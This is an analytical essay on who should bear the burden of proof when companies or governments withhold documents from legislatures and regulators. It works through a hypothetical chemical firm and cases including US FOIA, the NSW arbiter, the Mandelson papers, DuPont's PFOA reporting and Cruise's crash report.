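A reversed burden gives the holder a reason to explain its secrecy. If the prosecutor has to disprove every reasonable possibility of harm, Tarn's best strategy is to mention terrorism and say little else, because every further detail gives the prosecutor something to attack. If Tarn has to prove the danger, it will lose if it stays quiet. Justice Heydon made a similar point in *Momcilovic*, where he called the legal burden "unpalatable" but thought it made the accused more likely to give evidence.

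A common reason for protecting defendants is that the state has far greater resources than they do, and the legal scholar Andrew Ashworth defends the presumption of innocence partly on this ground. The reason is weaker when the defendant is a large company, which may have more lawyers than the parliamentary committee investigating it. The Consumer Action Law Centre told the Australian Law Reform Commission that the evidence of corporate misconduct is always inside the company, so the company should bear the burden of proof.

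Ian Dennis, another scholar the Commission cites, argues that people who choose to profit from a regulated activity accept the risk of having to account for apparent wrongdoing. The argument seems right for Tarn, which chose to store toxic gas, but it does not apply to a junior engineer or a neighbour whom the committee summons as a witness. So the case for reversing the burden is stronger for companies than for everyone who might receive an order.

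The obvious objection is that courts would convict people despite real doubt about their guilt. In the ten-document example, Tarn is guilty of withholding one document even though there is an even chance that withholding it was justified.

The Commission reports an argument that reversal is easier to justify for regulatory offences with light penalties. Supporters of reversal could apply this argument to section 11A, although six months in prison is not especially light. They could also reply that the bill would not have convicted federal officials who refused on a minister's instructions. For those officials, the burden of proof would have affected only whether the document was released. The objection is therefore weakest for the disputes that led to the bill and strongest for private companies and their employees.

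Neither the seriousness of withholding dangerous information nor the importance of a committee's inquiry justifies reversing the burden of proof. Justice Sachs of South Africa's Constitutional Court observed that if the gravity of a crime were a reason to weaken the presumption of innocence, the presumption would barely survive, because the same argument would apply to murder.

An evidential burden would be a weak compromise. Tarn would have to produce some evidence of danger, so unsupported claims would fail. The prosecutor would then have to disprove the danger beyond reasonable doubt, which is possible for only one document in the ten-document example.

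A better compromise is to set different burdens of proof for ordering someone to produce a document and for convicting them of withholding it. A court could order production whenever the holder failed to prove that secrecy was justified, but could convict only if the prosecutor disproved the justification beyond reasonable doubt. Tarn would have to hand over six documents but would be guilty of withholding only one.

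This arrangement has drawbacks. Kernot wanted the first refusal to carry a penalty, so that nobody could ignore a committee and wait for the court's order. Under the compromise, Tarn could withhold its five doubtful documents without penalty until a court ordered it to hand them over, although the court could discourage this by making Tarn pay the other side's legal costs. In Australia, the compromise would also revive Harry Evans's constitutional worry about judges ruling on secrecy outside a criminal defence. That worry may have been exaggerated, as Lindell thought, but a drafter would have to deal with it.

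Another objection is that the holder may have to reveal more secrets to protect the first one. To prove that its report would help a saboteur, Tarn might have to tell the court two things that aren't in the report: that the guards change at six and that one of the alarms is broken. A closed hearing keeps these facts from the public, but more people still learn them. An evidential burden has the same problem to a lesser extent, since Tarn must still point to some evidence. And if the prosecutor had to prove that the report was harmless, the prosecutor would need to know about the guards and the alarm too. So the objection is more a reason to limit who hears the evidence than to choose one burden over another.

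### US freedom of information law

Legislators can reverse the burden more freely where nobody risks a conviction. The Toxic Substances Control Act makes companies substantiate many of their secrecy claims. The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets people request records from federal agencies, goes further. If an agency refuses and the requester sues, the burden is on the agency "to sustain its action", according to the text in Access Reports' *Freedom of Information* (2000). The judge decides the question afresh instead of reviewing whether the agency's decision was reasonable, and may examine the records in private.

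Agencies usually try to meet this burden with written declarations from officials and a "Vaughn index", which lists the withheld records and the reason for withholding each one. These do not always satisfy the court. In one case described in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Rare victories in recent FOIA cases raise questions about judicial deference*, the FBI released documents it had previously withheld but did not explain why they could now be released, and the court found its index inadequate.

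Such results are unusual, as the title of that article suggests. Perlin (2020) studied lawsuits over the Act's national security exemption and found that the government often won without meeting its burden. Courts upheld its claims 76.2 per cent of the time when its submissions were substandard, and the quality of its declarations made no statistically significant difference to the outcome. Some of these rulings were probably right, since an agency can write a poor declaration about a document that deserves secrecy. But if judges were enforcing the burden, agencies should have won noticeably more often with good declarations than with bad ones.

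*Adjudicating Executive Privilege*, a study of cases from 1994 to 2004, found that federal trial courts also largely deferred to agencies that wanted to keep their internal deliberations secret. Kwoka (2011) found that less than 1 per cent of FOIA cases go to trial. Judges decide most of the others at summary judgment, by ruling on the written evidence. Requesters therefore rarely get to cross-examine the officials who say that disclosure would be dangerous.

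Deference can undo much of the effect of a reversed burden. Suppose the judge in the ten-document example trusts Tarn so much that the documents at 0.3, 0.45 and 0.5 seem more likely than not to deserve secrecy. Tarn still has the burden of proof, but it discloses three documents instead of six.

Some of this caution is reasonable. A judge who orders an agency to release a record under FOIA usually makes it public, and cannot correct a mistake about national security afterwards. The judge also knows that the official who signed the declaration has more experience of intelligence work. A mistake does less damage when a committee would read the document in private, so judges could be more sceptical in those cases, though they might not be.

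### Withheld evidence in EU product cases

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, usually called the Product Liability Directive, lets people claim compensation for damage caused by defective products, including software. It deals less directly with companies that withhold evidence.

Suppose a gas canister made by Tarn explodes in a customer's garage, and the customer sues. Under Article 9, the customer must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then require Tarn to disclose relevant evidence, such as its pressure tests, but only as much as is necessary and proportionate. If the tests contain trade secrets, the court can take steps to keep those secrets confidential.

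Under Article 10, the customer normally has to prove that the canister was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. But if Tarn fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the canister was defective. If the explosion is the sort of damage that such a defect typically causes, the court may also have to presume the causal link. Tarn can rebut these presumptions with other evidence, but this will be difficult if it withholds its own test results.

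The National Law Review's *EU Publishes New Product Liability Directive* (2024) quotes the reason for easing the claimant's burden, which is that manufacturers "have expert knowledge and are better informed than the injured person". This is the argument about peculiar knowledge again, but here a mistake costs the company money instead of giving it a criminal record.

The presumption also has some basis in common sense, because a company with reassuring test results will usually want to show them to the judge. American law has a milder version. *Absent Evidence* (Livermore) discusses a standard instruction that a jury may infer that a missing witness would have hurt the side that could have called them, unless the other side could have called them equally well. The inference from secrecy is weaker when the holder of the information has another reason to withhold it. Tarn might withhold good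 test results because they would reveal a valuable manufacturing process, although the court's power to keep them confidential makes that reason less convincing.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and the new rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December. By June, only Hungary had adopted the necessary legislation, and about a third of member states had published drafts, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, although its government said it would meet the deadline (Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026)). So nobody yet knows how readily national courts will apply the presumption, or how much evidence they will require from a company that tries to rebut it.

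The directive's approach would be hard to copy in a parliamentary inquiry, because a committee does not decide a claim that the holder of the information can lose. The committee can say in its report that it assumes the worst about what was withheld, but a company that can tolerate criticism may not care. A regulator could make better use of the idea, for example by treating a withheld safety test as a failed one and refusing to let Tarn build more tanks until the company produced the results.

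A presumption also lets the company keep the document secret. If Tarn's tests showed that every canister it had sold was unsafe, losing one lawsuit would cost it much less than revealing the results. Under section 11A, a judge would have ordered Tarn to produce the results, and could have punished it for contempt of court if it still refused.

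## Closed hearings and other ways to test a secret

Somebody has to read a disputed document before ruling on it, whichever side bears the burden of proof. That reader could be a judge, a retired judge who advises a legislature, or a few politicians bound by secrecy law. The choice affects who can argue, how long a ruling takes and who controls the document afterwards.

| Method | Who reads the document | Who argues for disclosure | Result |
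|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | The judge | The other side, if it knows enough to argue | A binding ruling |
| Special advocate | The judge and the advocate | The advocate | A binding ruling |
| New South Wales arbiter | Members of the upper house, then the arbiter | The member who disputes the claim | Advice on publication, which the house may reject |
| Intelligence and Security Committee (Britain, 2026) | Nine members of parliament | The members themselves | A decision on publication that ministers agreed not to overrule |
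| Judge assigned by statute (Germany) | The judge | The committee, or a quarter of its members | A binding ruling |

### A judge reading alone

Criminal courts have the most practice at this. In one British case, the prosecution said a man known as H had put a package of two kilos of heroin into a van at his timber yard. H said the officer who reported seeing this was lying, and asked for the police observation logs. His co-defendant wanted everything the police had on their informers. The prosecution claimed public interest immunity.

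Before the 1990s, prosecutors mostly decided for themselves what to withhold from the defence. According to the House of Lords' *Regina v. H* (2004), the defence commonly did not know what they had withheld, and there was no ruling to appeal against. The Court of Appeal then worked out three kinds of hearing. Usually the prosecution must tell the defence what category of material it holds, and both sides argue in open court. If naming the category would do harm, the defence learns only that the prosecution has made an application, and the judge hears it without the defence present. In "highly exceptional" cases, the defence is not even told that there is an application. The judge can always order a more open hearing than the prosecution asked for.

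However, a judge who hears only the side that wants secrecy may not know what to ask. Suppose Tarn Chemicals says its report shows which tank a saboteur should attack. The judge may not realise that the tank's poor condition is visible from the road, or that Tarn described it in a planning application. The committee's engineer could point this out, but only after reading the report.

Judges also need time to read. The trial judge in H's case received two lever arch files the day before the hearing and admitted giving them "only a very perfunctory perusal".

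The House of Lords held that the prosecution in a criminal trial may withhold material that would help the defendant only as far as the public interest requires, and never so far that the trial becomes unfair. If a fair trial is impossible without the material, the prosecution has to disclose it or drop the case. A parliamentary committee has no equivalent safeguard. If the judge wrongly accepts Tarn's claim, the inquiry continues without the report.

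### Special advocates

A special advocate is a lawyer who reads the secret material and argues for the party who may not see it. The advocate cannot reveal the material to that party and is not responsible to them as a lawyer normally is to a client. Usually the advocate and the party can talk freely until the advocate reads the material, after which the advocate needs the court's permission to talk to them.

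The judge in H's trial wanted to appoint a special advocate because a recent European judgment suggested that the trial might otherwise look unfair. The Court of Appeal thought this premature because the judge had not yet studied the files and might have decided to disclose them anyway. The House of Lords agreed, and treated special advocates as a last resort in criminal trials.

Britain's Justice and Security Act 2013 made closed hearings much more common in civil cases about national security. Under ordinary public interest immunity, if the judge upholds the claim, neither side can use the document. Under the Act, the judge can decide the case using a document that one party has never seen. The judge must first find that this would serve the fair and effective administration of justice. But once the procedure is under way, the court has to let a party withhold anything that would damage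 national security, however useful it would be to the other side. This rule is harsher than the balancing test in the 1994 Australian bill. Tarn's fear of saboteurs might justify withholding material under it, but its fear of competitors would not.

Special advocates would probably work better for committees than for defendants. H knew where he had been on the day of the arrest, and might have spotted a false entry in a police log that his advocate would miss. A committee has no private knowledge of Tarn's tanks that its advocate would lack. It can explain why it needs the report before the closed hearing, and the advocate can argue that need there. Because a lawyer is not much better than a judge at spotting a bad argument about toxic gas, the advocate should also be able to bring an engineer bound by the same secrecy rules.

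### The New South Wales arbiter

The upper house of the New South Wales parliament lets its members read the disputed documents first. Since *Egan v Chadwick*, the state government has had to give the house every document the house orders, except certain cabinet documents. A Senate committee examined the system in 2014, and its findings appear in the Parliament of Australia's *An option for reform*. Most of the details come from David Blunt, then the house's Clerk.

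The government delivers the documents with an index that gives each one's date, author and description. If it wants some of them kept secret, it lists those separately and gives its reasons. The Clerk publishes the index and the reasons but keeps the secret documents in his custody, where members can read them after signing a register but cannot copy them.

A member who thinks a claim is weak can dispute it in writing. The house's President then appoints an arbiter, who must be a retired Supreme Court judge or a senior barrister. The arbiter reads the documents and weighs the government's reasons against the public interest in open and accountable government. Unlike a judge, the arbiter can look beyond whether a document is privileged in law. The arbiter's report stays confidential until the house votes to release it, and no one may publish the documents until the house votes to allow it.

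The main advantage of this design is that the inquiry can continue during the dispute, because the members already have the information. The arbiter advises only on whether the public should have it too.

Blunt said that the house follows the arbiter's advice in the overwhelming majority of cases. The share of claims that arbiters uphold would better indicate how honestly the government makes them. The NSW Legislative Council's *The Legislative Council and Responsible Government* has an appendix listing the arbiters' reports from 1998 to 2017, which could be used to start a count.

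There is some evidence that the government overclaims. Keith Mason, a retired judge who has served as arbiter, raised concerns in several reports about the substance of the claims, and proposed a meeting that took place in November 2020, according to the NSW Legislative Council (2021). An exaggerated claim has little downside for the government and at least delays publication. But there have also been complaints that the government does not always get a chance to add to its reasons after the arbiter is appointed.

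Rosemary Laing, the Clerk of the Senate, called this "the best system around at the moment". The Senate committee liked it too, but doubted that federal ministers would ever let senators read sensitive papers before a ruling. It suggested sending disputed documents directly to an arbiter instead. The Senate had done something similar in the early 1990s, when it ordered the Auditor-General to investigate a dispute over government leases in Melbourne. The Auditor-General already had the power to demand the papers, so the Senate did not need ministers to cooperate. A private arbiter without that power could not review the documents if the government refused to hand them over.

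### The Winnipeg documents

In January 2021, Canada's public health agency dismissed two scientists from its Winnipeg laboratory, which handled deadly viruses. A House of Commons committee on relations with China wanted to know why. The agency supplied redacted papers, and on 2 June the House ordered it to produce them in full (Chaplin, 2021, *Canadian conflict over contempt of Parliament and national security creates constitutional conundrum*). The House's lawyer, the Law Clerk, would have reviewed them and advised the committee on national security.

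The government offered the papers instead to the National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians. Its members sit in parliament, but the committee is part of the executive. Ministers can withhold information from it, and it reports to the prime minister, who has the final say on what anyone else may learn. The House had good reason to refuse, since accepting would have let the government rule on its own claim.

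On 17 June the House found the agency in contempt. Four days later, the agency's president appeared there for a reprimand but did not bring the papers. On the day of the reprimand, the government asked the Federal Court to decide what it had to disclose. The government relied on a statute that lets judges balance national security against the needs of a "proceeding", defined as one before any court, person or body that can compel information.

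Chaplin, who was senior counsel to the House until 2017, argues that the court had no power to hear the case. A judge who weighed the House's need for the papers would be questioning its reasons for ordering them, which the Bill of Rights of 1689 forbids. He says parliament can give up this protection only by clear words in a statute, and a general reference to a "proceeding" is not clear enough. The argument is persuasive, though Chaplin's former job inclines him to it. It would not have applied to the 1994 Australian bill, which expressly gave the court jurisdiction.

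No Canadian judge ruled on the point. Parliament dissolved on 15 August for an election, and the government withdrew its application two days later.

In late 2022 the four largest parties agreed on a better arrangement. One member from each would read the papers in full after promising to keep them secret. If the members wanted to publish something the government wanted to withhold, three retired judges would decide, and the government would accept their decision. The papers became public in February 2024. The members who had read them thought much of the disputed information had been withheld to protect the agency from embarrassment rather than to protect national security.

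### The Mandelson papers

The British House of Commons used a small committee on a larger scale in 2026. Peter Mandelson had lost his job as ambassador to Washington over his links with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and the Conservatives wanted the papers on his appointment. They used a humble address, which is formally a request to the monarch but works as an order to produce documents.

Keir Starmer, then prime minister, first wanted the head of the civil service to decide which papers were too sensitive to publish. According to The Independent's *MPs back release of files on Mandelson appointment as US ambassador*, he gave way when his own party threatened to revolt. The motion passed on 4 February and required the government to send papers "prejudicial to UK national security or international relations" to the Intelligence and Security Committee instead of publishing them (TheyWorkForYou,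 2026).

This committee has nine members from both Houses, and the Official Secrets Act applies to them as strictly as it does to intelligence officers such as David Shayler. The motion did not say whether the government could overrule the committee. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Press Notice* (2026) of 26 February reports that officials conceded in writing that the government could not. Without that concession, the committee would have been in much the same position as the Canadian committee that the House had rejected.

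The Intelligence and Security Committee considered its first document on 5 March and ordered the one redaction the government had proposed, according to its *Press Notice* (2026) of 11 March. On 28 April its chair, Lord Beamish, told the House of Lords about "another five-hour meeting" (quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Lord Mandelson Humble Address* (2026)). By 15 May the committee had decided on redactions to 337 documents, according to Nation.Cymru's *Redactions to Mandelson documents ‘too broad’, says intelligence watchdog*.

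The government also removed the names of junior officials, contact details, other people's personal data and some legal advice, and it withheld some vetting documents entirely. Jeremy Wright, the committee's deputy chair, gave commercial confidentiality and protecting the monarch as further reasons for redactions. In the debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Lord Mandelson* (2026), he said that he had considerable sympathy with some of these reasons, but that the House had no way to check whether the redactions went further than necessary. He argued that if ministers wanted more exceptions, they should have asked the House to change its order.

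Darren Jones, the minister responsible, replied that earlier governments had made similar redactions and that an independent barrister had overseen the process. Jones was right to remove details nobody needs, such as a junior official's telephone number. But Wright was right about the procedure, because the committee could test only claims about security and foreign relations. That gave the government some incentive to withhold embarrassing material on another ground.

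Jones said that people would not answer vetting questions about their money and past relationships honestly if politicians might read the answers. Lewis (2026), in *Cabinet Office*, objected that the committee had never leaked in more than 30 years, so giving it the answers would not lead to their publication. That addresses the risk of a leak, but somebody might still conceal an affair from the vetting officers simply because nine politicians could later read about it. Jones (2026), in *Closing Statement on the Humble Address*, quotes Lord Beamish as agreeing that the committee should not receive the larger vetting documents. The committee did get the vetting summary and recommendation, which were more useful for finding out why officials had approved the appointment.

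The government published two batches of papers, on 11 March and 1 June, but held some back at the request of the police, who were investigating Mandelson. He denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors had not charged him by late November. In a letter to Lord Beamish on 5 November, Little (2026), the most senior official in the Cabinet Office, said the police had cleared some of these papers and that officials would check whether any needed to go to the committee. Taylor reports in *More Peter Mandelson files expected to be published by Government* that the committee saw the new batch before its release on 26 November. According to LBC's *Fresh Mandelson files show Foreign Office defended vetting*, the batch included an email in which an official explained that vetting looks mainly at a person's close contacts of recent years. Other papers remained with the police.

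### A judge assigned by statute

German law lets judges rule on these disputes without anyone having to commit an offence first. Under section 18 of the law on committees of inquiry, passed in 2001, the federal government must give a committee the files relevant to its inquiry, within constitutional limits. A minister who refuses must give written reasons, and the Federal Constitutional Court can rule on the refusal. If the minister supplies the files but classifies them as secret, an investigating judge at the Federal Court of Justice can rule on the classification.

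A quarter of the committee's members can bring either kind of case, so a suit does not depend on the governing parties, which normally have a majority on the committee and little wish to sue their own ministers. Under the 1994 Australian bill, by contrast, a prosecution needed a vote of the House. The German law also separates what a committee may read from what it may discuss in public, so a judge can rule on publication without reopening the question of access.

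The opposition does not always win. In 2016 the Constitutional Court let the government withhold a list of search terms that the US National Security Agency had given to German intelligence, because disclosing it could have damaged cooperation between the two countries' agencies. A former judge appointed by the government had read the list and reported to the committee. The opposition wanted more than this, but the report meant the committee did not have to rely on the government's word alone.

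### Speed, expertise and leaks

The Mandelson committee went through 337 documents in about ten weeks. The Winnipeg papers took almost three years from the first request, mostly because the parties had to invent a procedure after the dispute began. A legislature can avoid most of that delay by choosing its referee in advance.

None of these readers would know much about Tarn's tanks. Members of the Intelligence and Security Committee have experience with secret sources, and judges are used to weighing competing interests, but it takes a chemist to tell whether a competitor could copy a chemical process from a safety report. For company secrets, a good technical adviser probably matters more than whether the person in charge is a judge or a politician.

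A company might also prefer a judge as fairer. Politicians who have publicly accused Tarn of negligence are poorly placed to decide whether its secrecy is justified. New South Wales reduces this problem by using an outside arbiter, and Blunt told the Senate committee that he knew of no partisan dispute over an arbiter's appointment.

The usual argument against letting politicians read secrets is that they will leak them. Blunt said that nobody had leaked a document covered by a secrecy claim in 15 years, and Julian Lewis, a former chair of the Intelligence and Security Committee, said the same of that committee. Both men were defending their own institutions, but journalists would probably have noticed frequent leaks. Ordinary committees seem to do worse, since many of the Australian Senate's proven contempts involve leaked committee papers. The more secure bodies limit the number of readers,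 forbid copies, or threaten members with prosecution, and any legislature could adopt at least the first two.

### Publication after disclosure

Suppose a judge orders Tarn to give its report to a committee, expecting the members to read it in private. A month later, during a public debate, one of them reads out the number of the weakest tank. The judge can do nothing. Macphail (2010) explains in *Is Parliamentary Privilege Incompatible with a Modern View of the Public Interest?* that the Bill of Rights gives members absolute immunity for what they say in parliamentary proceedings, even if they act from malice. Courts also leave each House to manage its internal affairs. For these reasons, the 1994 bill left later publication to the Houses.

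The judge therefore has to guess what the committee will do, and the guess can decide the case. Suppose the committee's need for the report is worth 20 points, the harm if only members read it is 2, and the harm if the public reads it is 100. If *p* is the probability of publication, the expected harm is 2(1 − *p*) + 100*p*, or 2 + 98*p*. Disclosure is worthwhile only if this is less than 20, which means *p* must be below about 18 per cent. The judge should order disclosure if *p* is 10 per cent, because the expected harm is 11.8, but refuse if *p* is 30 per cent, because the expected harm is then 31.4.

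A judge would find it difficult to estimate *p*, because asking members what they plan to do with the report comes close to questioning parliamentary proceedings. Macphail notes that courts may now use those proceedings to establish uncontentious historical facts, so a judge could perhaps take into account that a committee had published confidential papers before, as a House of Commons committee did with Facebook's sealed emails. A committee that wants to be given confidential material in future therefore has a practical reason to keep this report secret.

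Legislators can close the gap by statute, but they may dislike what they have to give up. Members of the Canadian intelligence committee lose their immunity if they reveal its secrets in parliament. This deters leaks, but there it protects a system in which the prime minister decides what to release. The Winnipeg agreement was more balanced because retired judges decided what to publish, though it depended on the parties keeping their word.

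A judge can also give the committee a version of Tarn's report without the tank numbers, so that members cannot publish them. This would work well for an inquiry into how far the gas could travel, but would be useless for one into why Tarn had not repaired its weakest tank.

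## Duties to report risks without being asked

A secrecy claim can be tested only after somebody has asked for the document. In May 1997 the EPA asked DuPont for its "known toxicological information" about PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon. DuPont replied a month later but left out blood tests from 1981, which showed that PFOA could pass from a pregnant worker to her fetus. The agency did not know about the tests, so it had no reason to think anything was missing. It found out in 2001 from a lawyer who was suing the company.

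Under a standing duty to report, the agency should have received those tests 16 years before it asked for them. Such a duty needs a trigger that defines what a company must report and a standard of knowledge that defines how sure the company must be. It also needs a deadline and a way to detect failures to report. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act is fairly strong on all of these except detection.

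### How section 8(e) works

Section 8(e) took effect on January 1, 1977, and the EPA did not have to write rules first. It requires companies to report substantial risks to health or the environment. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) explains that the more serious the harm, the less it matters how many people might be exposed. The agency presumes exposure for cancer and birth defects, so a company must report tumours in rats even if the chemical has never left the laboratory.

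The standard of knowledge is low because, as EPA points out, reasonable support for a conclusion usually comes before the conclusion itself. According to the agency's *Basic Information*, preliminary results and draft reports may be enough.

Suppose Tarn Chemicals finds tumours in nine of 50 rats that breathed its gas and in one of 50 that did not. Tarn's toxicologist suspects a problem with the rats' feed and wants to repeat the study, which would take two years. Tarn must still report the first result now. It may not wait for a full risk assessment, or withhold the result because it thinks the gas's benefits outweigh the risk. The rule is sensible because a company that dislikes a result can nearly always think of another study to run before reporting it.

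In 2003, the EPA extended the deadline from 15 working days to the current 30 calendar days. A company need not report something if it actually knows that the agency has already been adequately informed of it.

Detection is much weaker, because EPA cannot see a company's files. The duty also covers only information that a company has obtained, so a company that never tests its chemicals has little to report. EPA's *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request (ICR)* notes that nearly all reports come from large and medium-sized companies, mainly because they can afford toxicity tests. EPA expects about 552 notices a year from 35 companies. The Act lets EPA order tests, but EPA won't think to do so unless it already suspects a chemical.

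### The amnesty of the 1990s

By 1991 the EPA had found in several enforcement cases that companies were explaining away serious results instead of reporting them. Some companies replied that the agency had changed its interpretation of the law, and that its very high penalties discouraged them from searching their old files. The agency denied changing anything but offered a partial amnesty, the Compliance Audit Program.

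A company that joined had to search its files and hand over every study it should have reported. It paid $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for each other study, up to a total of $1 million. A company with 167 unreported animal studies reached the cap and paid nothing for any more it found, which gave the worst offenders a reason to keep looking. If a company decided that a study was not reportable and the agency later disagreed, the normal penalties applied.

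The original deadline for the search was October 1991, but the EPA extended it and allowed companies with large archives to ask for more time (EPA, 1991). The agency did not announce the settlements until October 1996.

According to EPA's *Supporting Statement for a Request for OMB Review*, 123 companies took part and made about 10,500 submissions, more than half of all the section 8(e) notices the agency received between 1977 and November 2013. Companies averaged about 85 submissions each, which at $6,000 per submission would have cost the average company roughly $510,000.

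The 10,500 submissions show that the duty had been failing badly for 14 years, but not that companies had hidden that many serious dangers. Participants had good reason to submit doubtful studies, since leaving one out risked a full penalty and including it cost little or nothing. Some companies had probably also misread the law in good faith. Still, the agency got far more information by reducing penalties for companies that came forward than it had by threatening large fines.

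### DuPont and PFOA

DuPont joined the amnesty and settled with the agency in October 1996, but it did not hand over the 1981 blood tests. Doing so would apparently have cost it $15,000 at most.

The EPA announced a case against DuPont in July 2004 (EPA 2004). It alleged that DuPont had withheld the blood tests and had detected PFOA in public water supplies near its West Virginia plant as early as the mid-1980s. By 1991 the company knew that the level exceeded its own guideline for safe exposure. Robert Bilott, the lawyer who exposed this, had obtained the documents through a class action over the water.

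In a settlement memo that it later put online, EPA (2013) calculated that the largest possible fine for withholding the blood tests was $183.8 million. The law allowed $25,000 a day, rising to $27,500 in 1997, and DuPont had withheld the tests for 7,204 days.

The agency did not expect to collect anything close to this amount. Its penalty policy reserved full daily fines for failures to report that had directly disrupted its work on serious risks. If a judge found no such disruption, the fine would fall to about $6.1 million. If the judge applied a time limit on civil penalties and counted only the five years before the complaint, the fine would fall to $16.6 million. If the judge did both, it would fall to about $550,000.

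DuPont argued that it had already reported similar results in animals and that the human data merely confirmed them. The agency answered that it had never had human data before. That seems right, since the main question about any animal result is whether it also holds for people.

EPA and DuPont settled in December 2005. DuPont paid $10.25 million for eight alleged violations, seven of them under section 8(e), and agreed to spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. EPA (2005) called it the largest civil administrative penalty in the agency's history. The company admitted no liability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*.

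The amnesty had made the case harder to prove. The agency was rewriting its guidance on air and water contamination while the amnesty ran, and DuPont claimed that the agency had waived enforcement for that kind of information. The judge said she was "having great difficulty making sense" of the documents, and the agency admitted that it might recover nothing for the drinking water. Anyone who designs an amnesty should therefore say precisely what companies must still report while it lasts.

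The case did seem to encourage reporting, as the EPA memo describes a significant increase in notices after the first complaint. From July 2006 DuPont handed over 176 more studies of rats that had inhaled chemicals, and labelled 57 of them as section 8(e) reports, according to a case record in AI Analytics' *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company*. DuPont settled that case in December 2010 for $3.3 million. This was about $58,000 for each of the 57 studies, nearly ten times what companies paid per animal study under the amnesty.

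### The Cruise robotaxi crash

On the night of October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, had issued a standing order in 2021 that required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. They had to report serious crashes within a day and provide an update after ten days. Cruise reported the collision but left out the dragging.

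More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next morning, according to a review by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise had hired. The employees planned to play the full video and let officials see the dragging for themselves, but a poor internet connection interfered. The review blamed bad leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators rather than a plan to deceive them. However, Cruise later admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

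| Authority | Date | Penalty for Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | October 2023 | Suspension of its driverless permits |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | September 2024 | $1.5 million, with closer supervision |
| US Justice Department | November 2024 | $500,000, with prosecution deferred |

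The payments add up to about $2.1 million, a trivial sum next to the more than $10 billion General Motors spent on the business. The suspension hurt Cruise far more, but it was only partly a penalty for the report, since the Department of Motor Vehicles based it on the danger of the cars as well as on Cruise's misrepresentations. The chief executive resigned within a month, and Cruise soon laid off about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, citing the cost and the competition.

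Cruise could not have kept the crash secret, because police and paramedics had attended it, but there was a temptation to report only the part that everyone knew about. A standing duty should therefore specify what a report must contain as well as which event triggers it. In this case, requiring companies to attach all video until the car finally came to rest would probably have been enough.

### When silence pays

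Suppose Tarn would gain *G* by keeping quiet about a risk, the regulator has a probability *p* of finding out, and the fine is *F*. If Tarn cares only about money, silence pays whenever *G* is greater than *pF*. A $1 million fine with a 10 per cent chance of detection deters Tarn only if it would gain less than $100,000 by staying silent. If reporting the risk would force Tarn to replace a $5 million tank, the fine would have to exceed $50 million at the same chance of detection.

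Deterrence depends on the fine a company expects to pay, which may be much smaller than the maximum. DuPont's settlement was less than 6 per cent of the theoretical maximum for the blood tests alone. Delay weakens deterrence further, because with interest at 5 per cent a year, a company can cover a $10.25 million fine due in 24 years by setting aside about $3.2 million today.

Daily fines are meant to make silence more expensive, but they also discourage companies that have already stayed silent from confessing. A company that has kept quiet for ten years at $25,000 a day owes about $91 million. If it has a 10 per cent chance of being caught, silence costs it about $9 million on average, so it will confess only if the regulator offers a discount of more than 90 per cent. The 1991 amnesty offered a much larger discount.

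An amnesty may lead companies to put off reporting until the next one. The EPA called its program a one-time offer and warned that it would pursue companies that stayed out. But it later struck a similar bargain with Hewlett-Packard, which agreed to audit its facilities after a complaint in 1998, with its liability for the audit capped at $600,000. EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results* says that the company then submitted nine section 8(e) reports, each of which would otherwise have been a million-dollar case. A bargain offered only to companies that the agency has already caught is less likely to encourage delay than a general amnesty, because companies can't count on being offered one.

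Raising the chance of detection is often better than raising the fine, and employees are the obvious source of reports. If each person who knows a secret has an independent 2 per cent chance of telling the regulator, the regulator will find out 18 per cent of the time when ten people know and 87 per cent of the time when 100 people know. The true figures are probably lower because employees influence one another and fear the same boss, but protecting or rewarding whistleblowers can raise them at little cost to companies that obey the law.

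Very large fines can also backfire because a company can avoid them by not looking for risks. Tarn might cancel its rat study if a bad result would create a duty to report and a huge penalty for any mistake. A regulator can prevent this by requiring certain tests and by punishing concealment much more heavily than an honest delay.

The calculation applies only if companies weigh their options, and Cruise's employees seem to have acted in a disorganised way on the morning after the crash, without weighing anything. In such a company, clear instructions and a named person responsible for the report would help more than a bigger fine.

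### The privilege against self-incrimination

A standing duty can require people to report facts that prove they broke the law. If Tarn's valve leaks because an engineer skipped an inspection, an honest report of the leak may lead to the engineer's conviction. The Fifth Amendment to the US constitution protects people from having to give evidence against themselves in a criminal case.

US corporations have no privilege against self-incrimination. The Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that a corporation is a creature of the state, which grants it special powers and may inspect how it uses them. The rule also has a practical basis, since the evidence of corporate crime is mostly in corporate records and a privilege for companies would put much of it out of reach. Australia's High Court reached the same result in a 1993 case about Caltex, an oil company, but English law lets companies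 claim the privilege.

The rule on companies sometimes affects individuals too. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the president and sole shareholder of two companies objected to a subpoena for their records, arguing that handing them over would incriminate him. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that he had to produce them, but barred prosecutors from telling the jury that he was the one who produced them.

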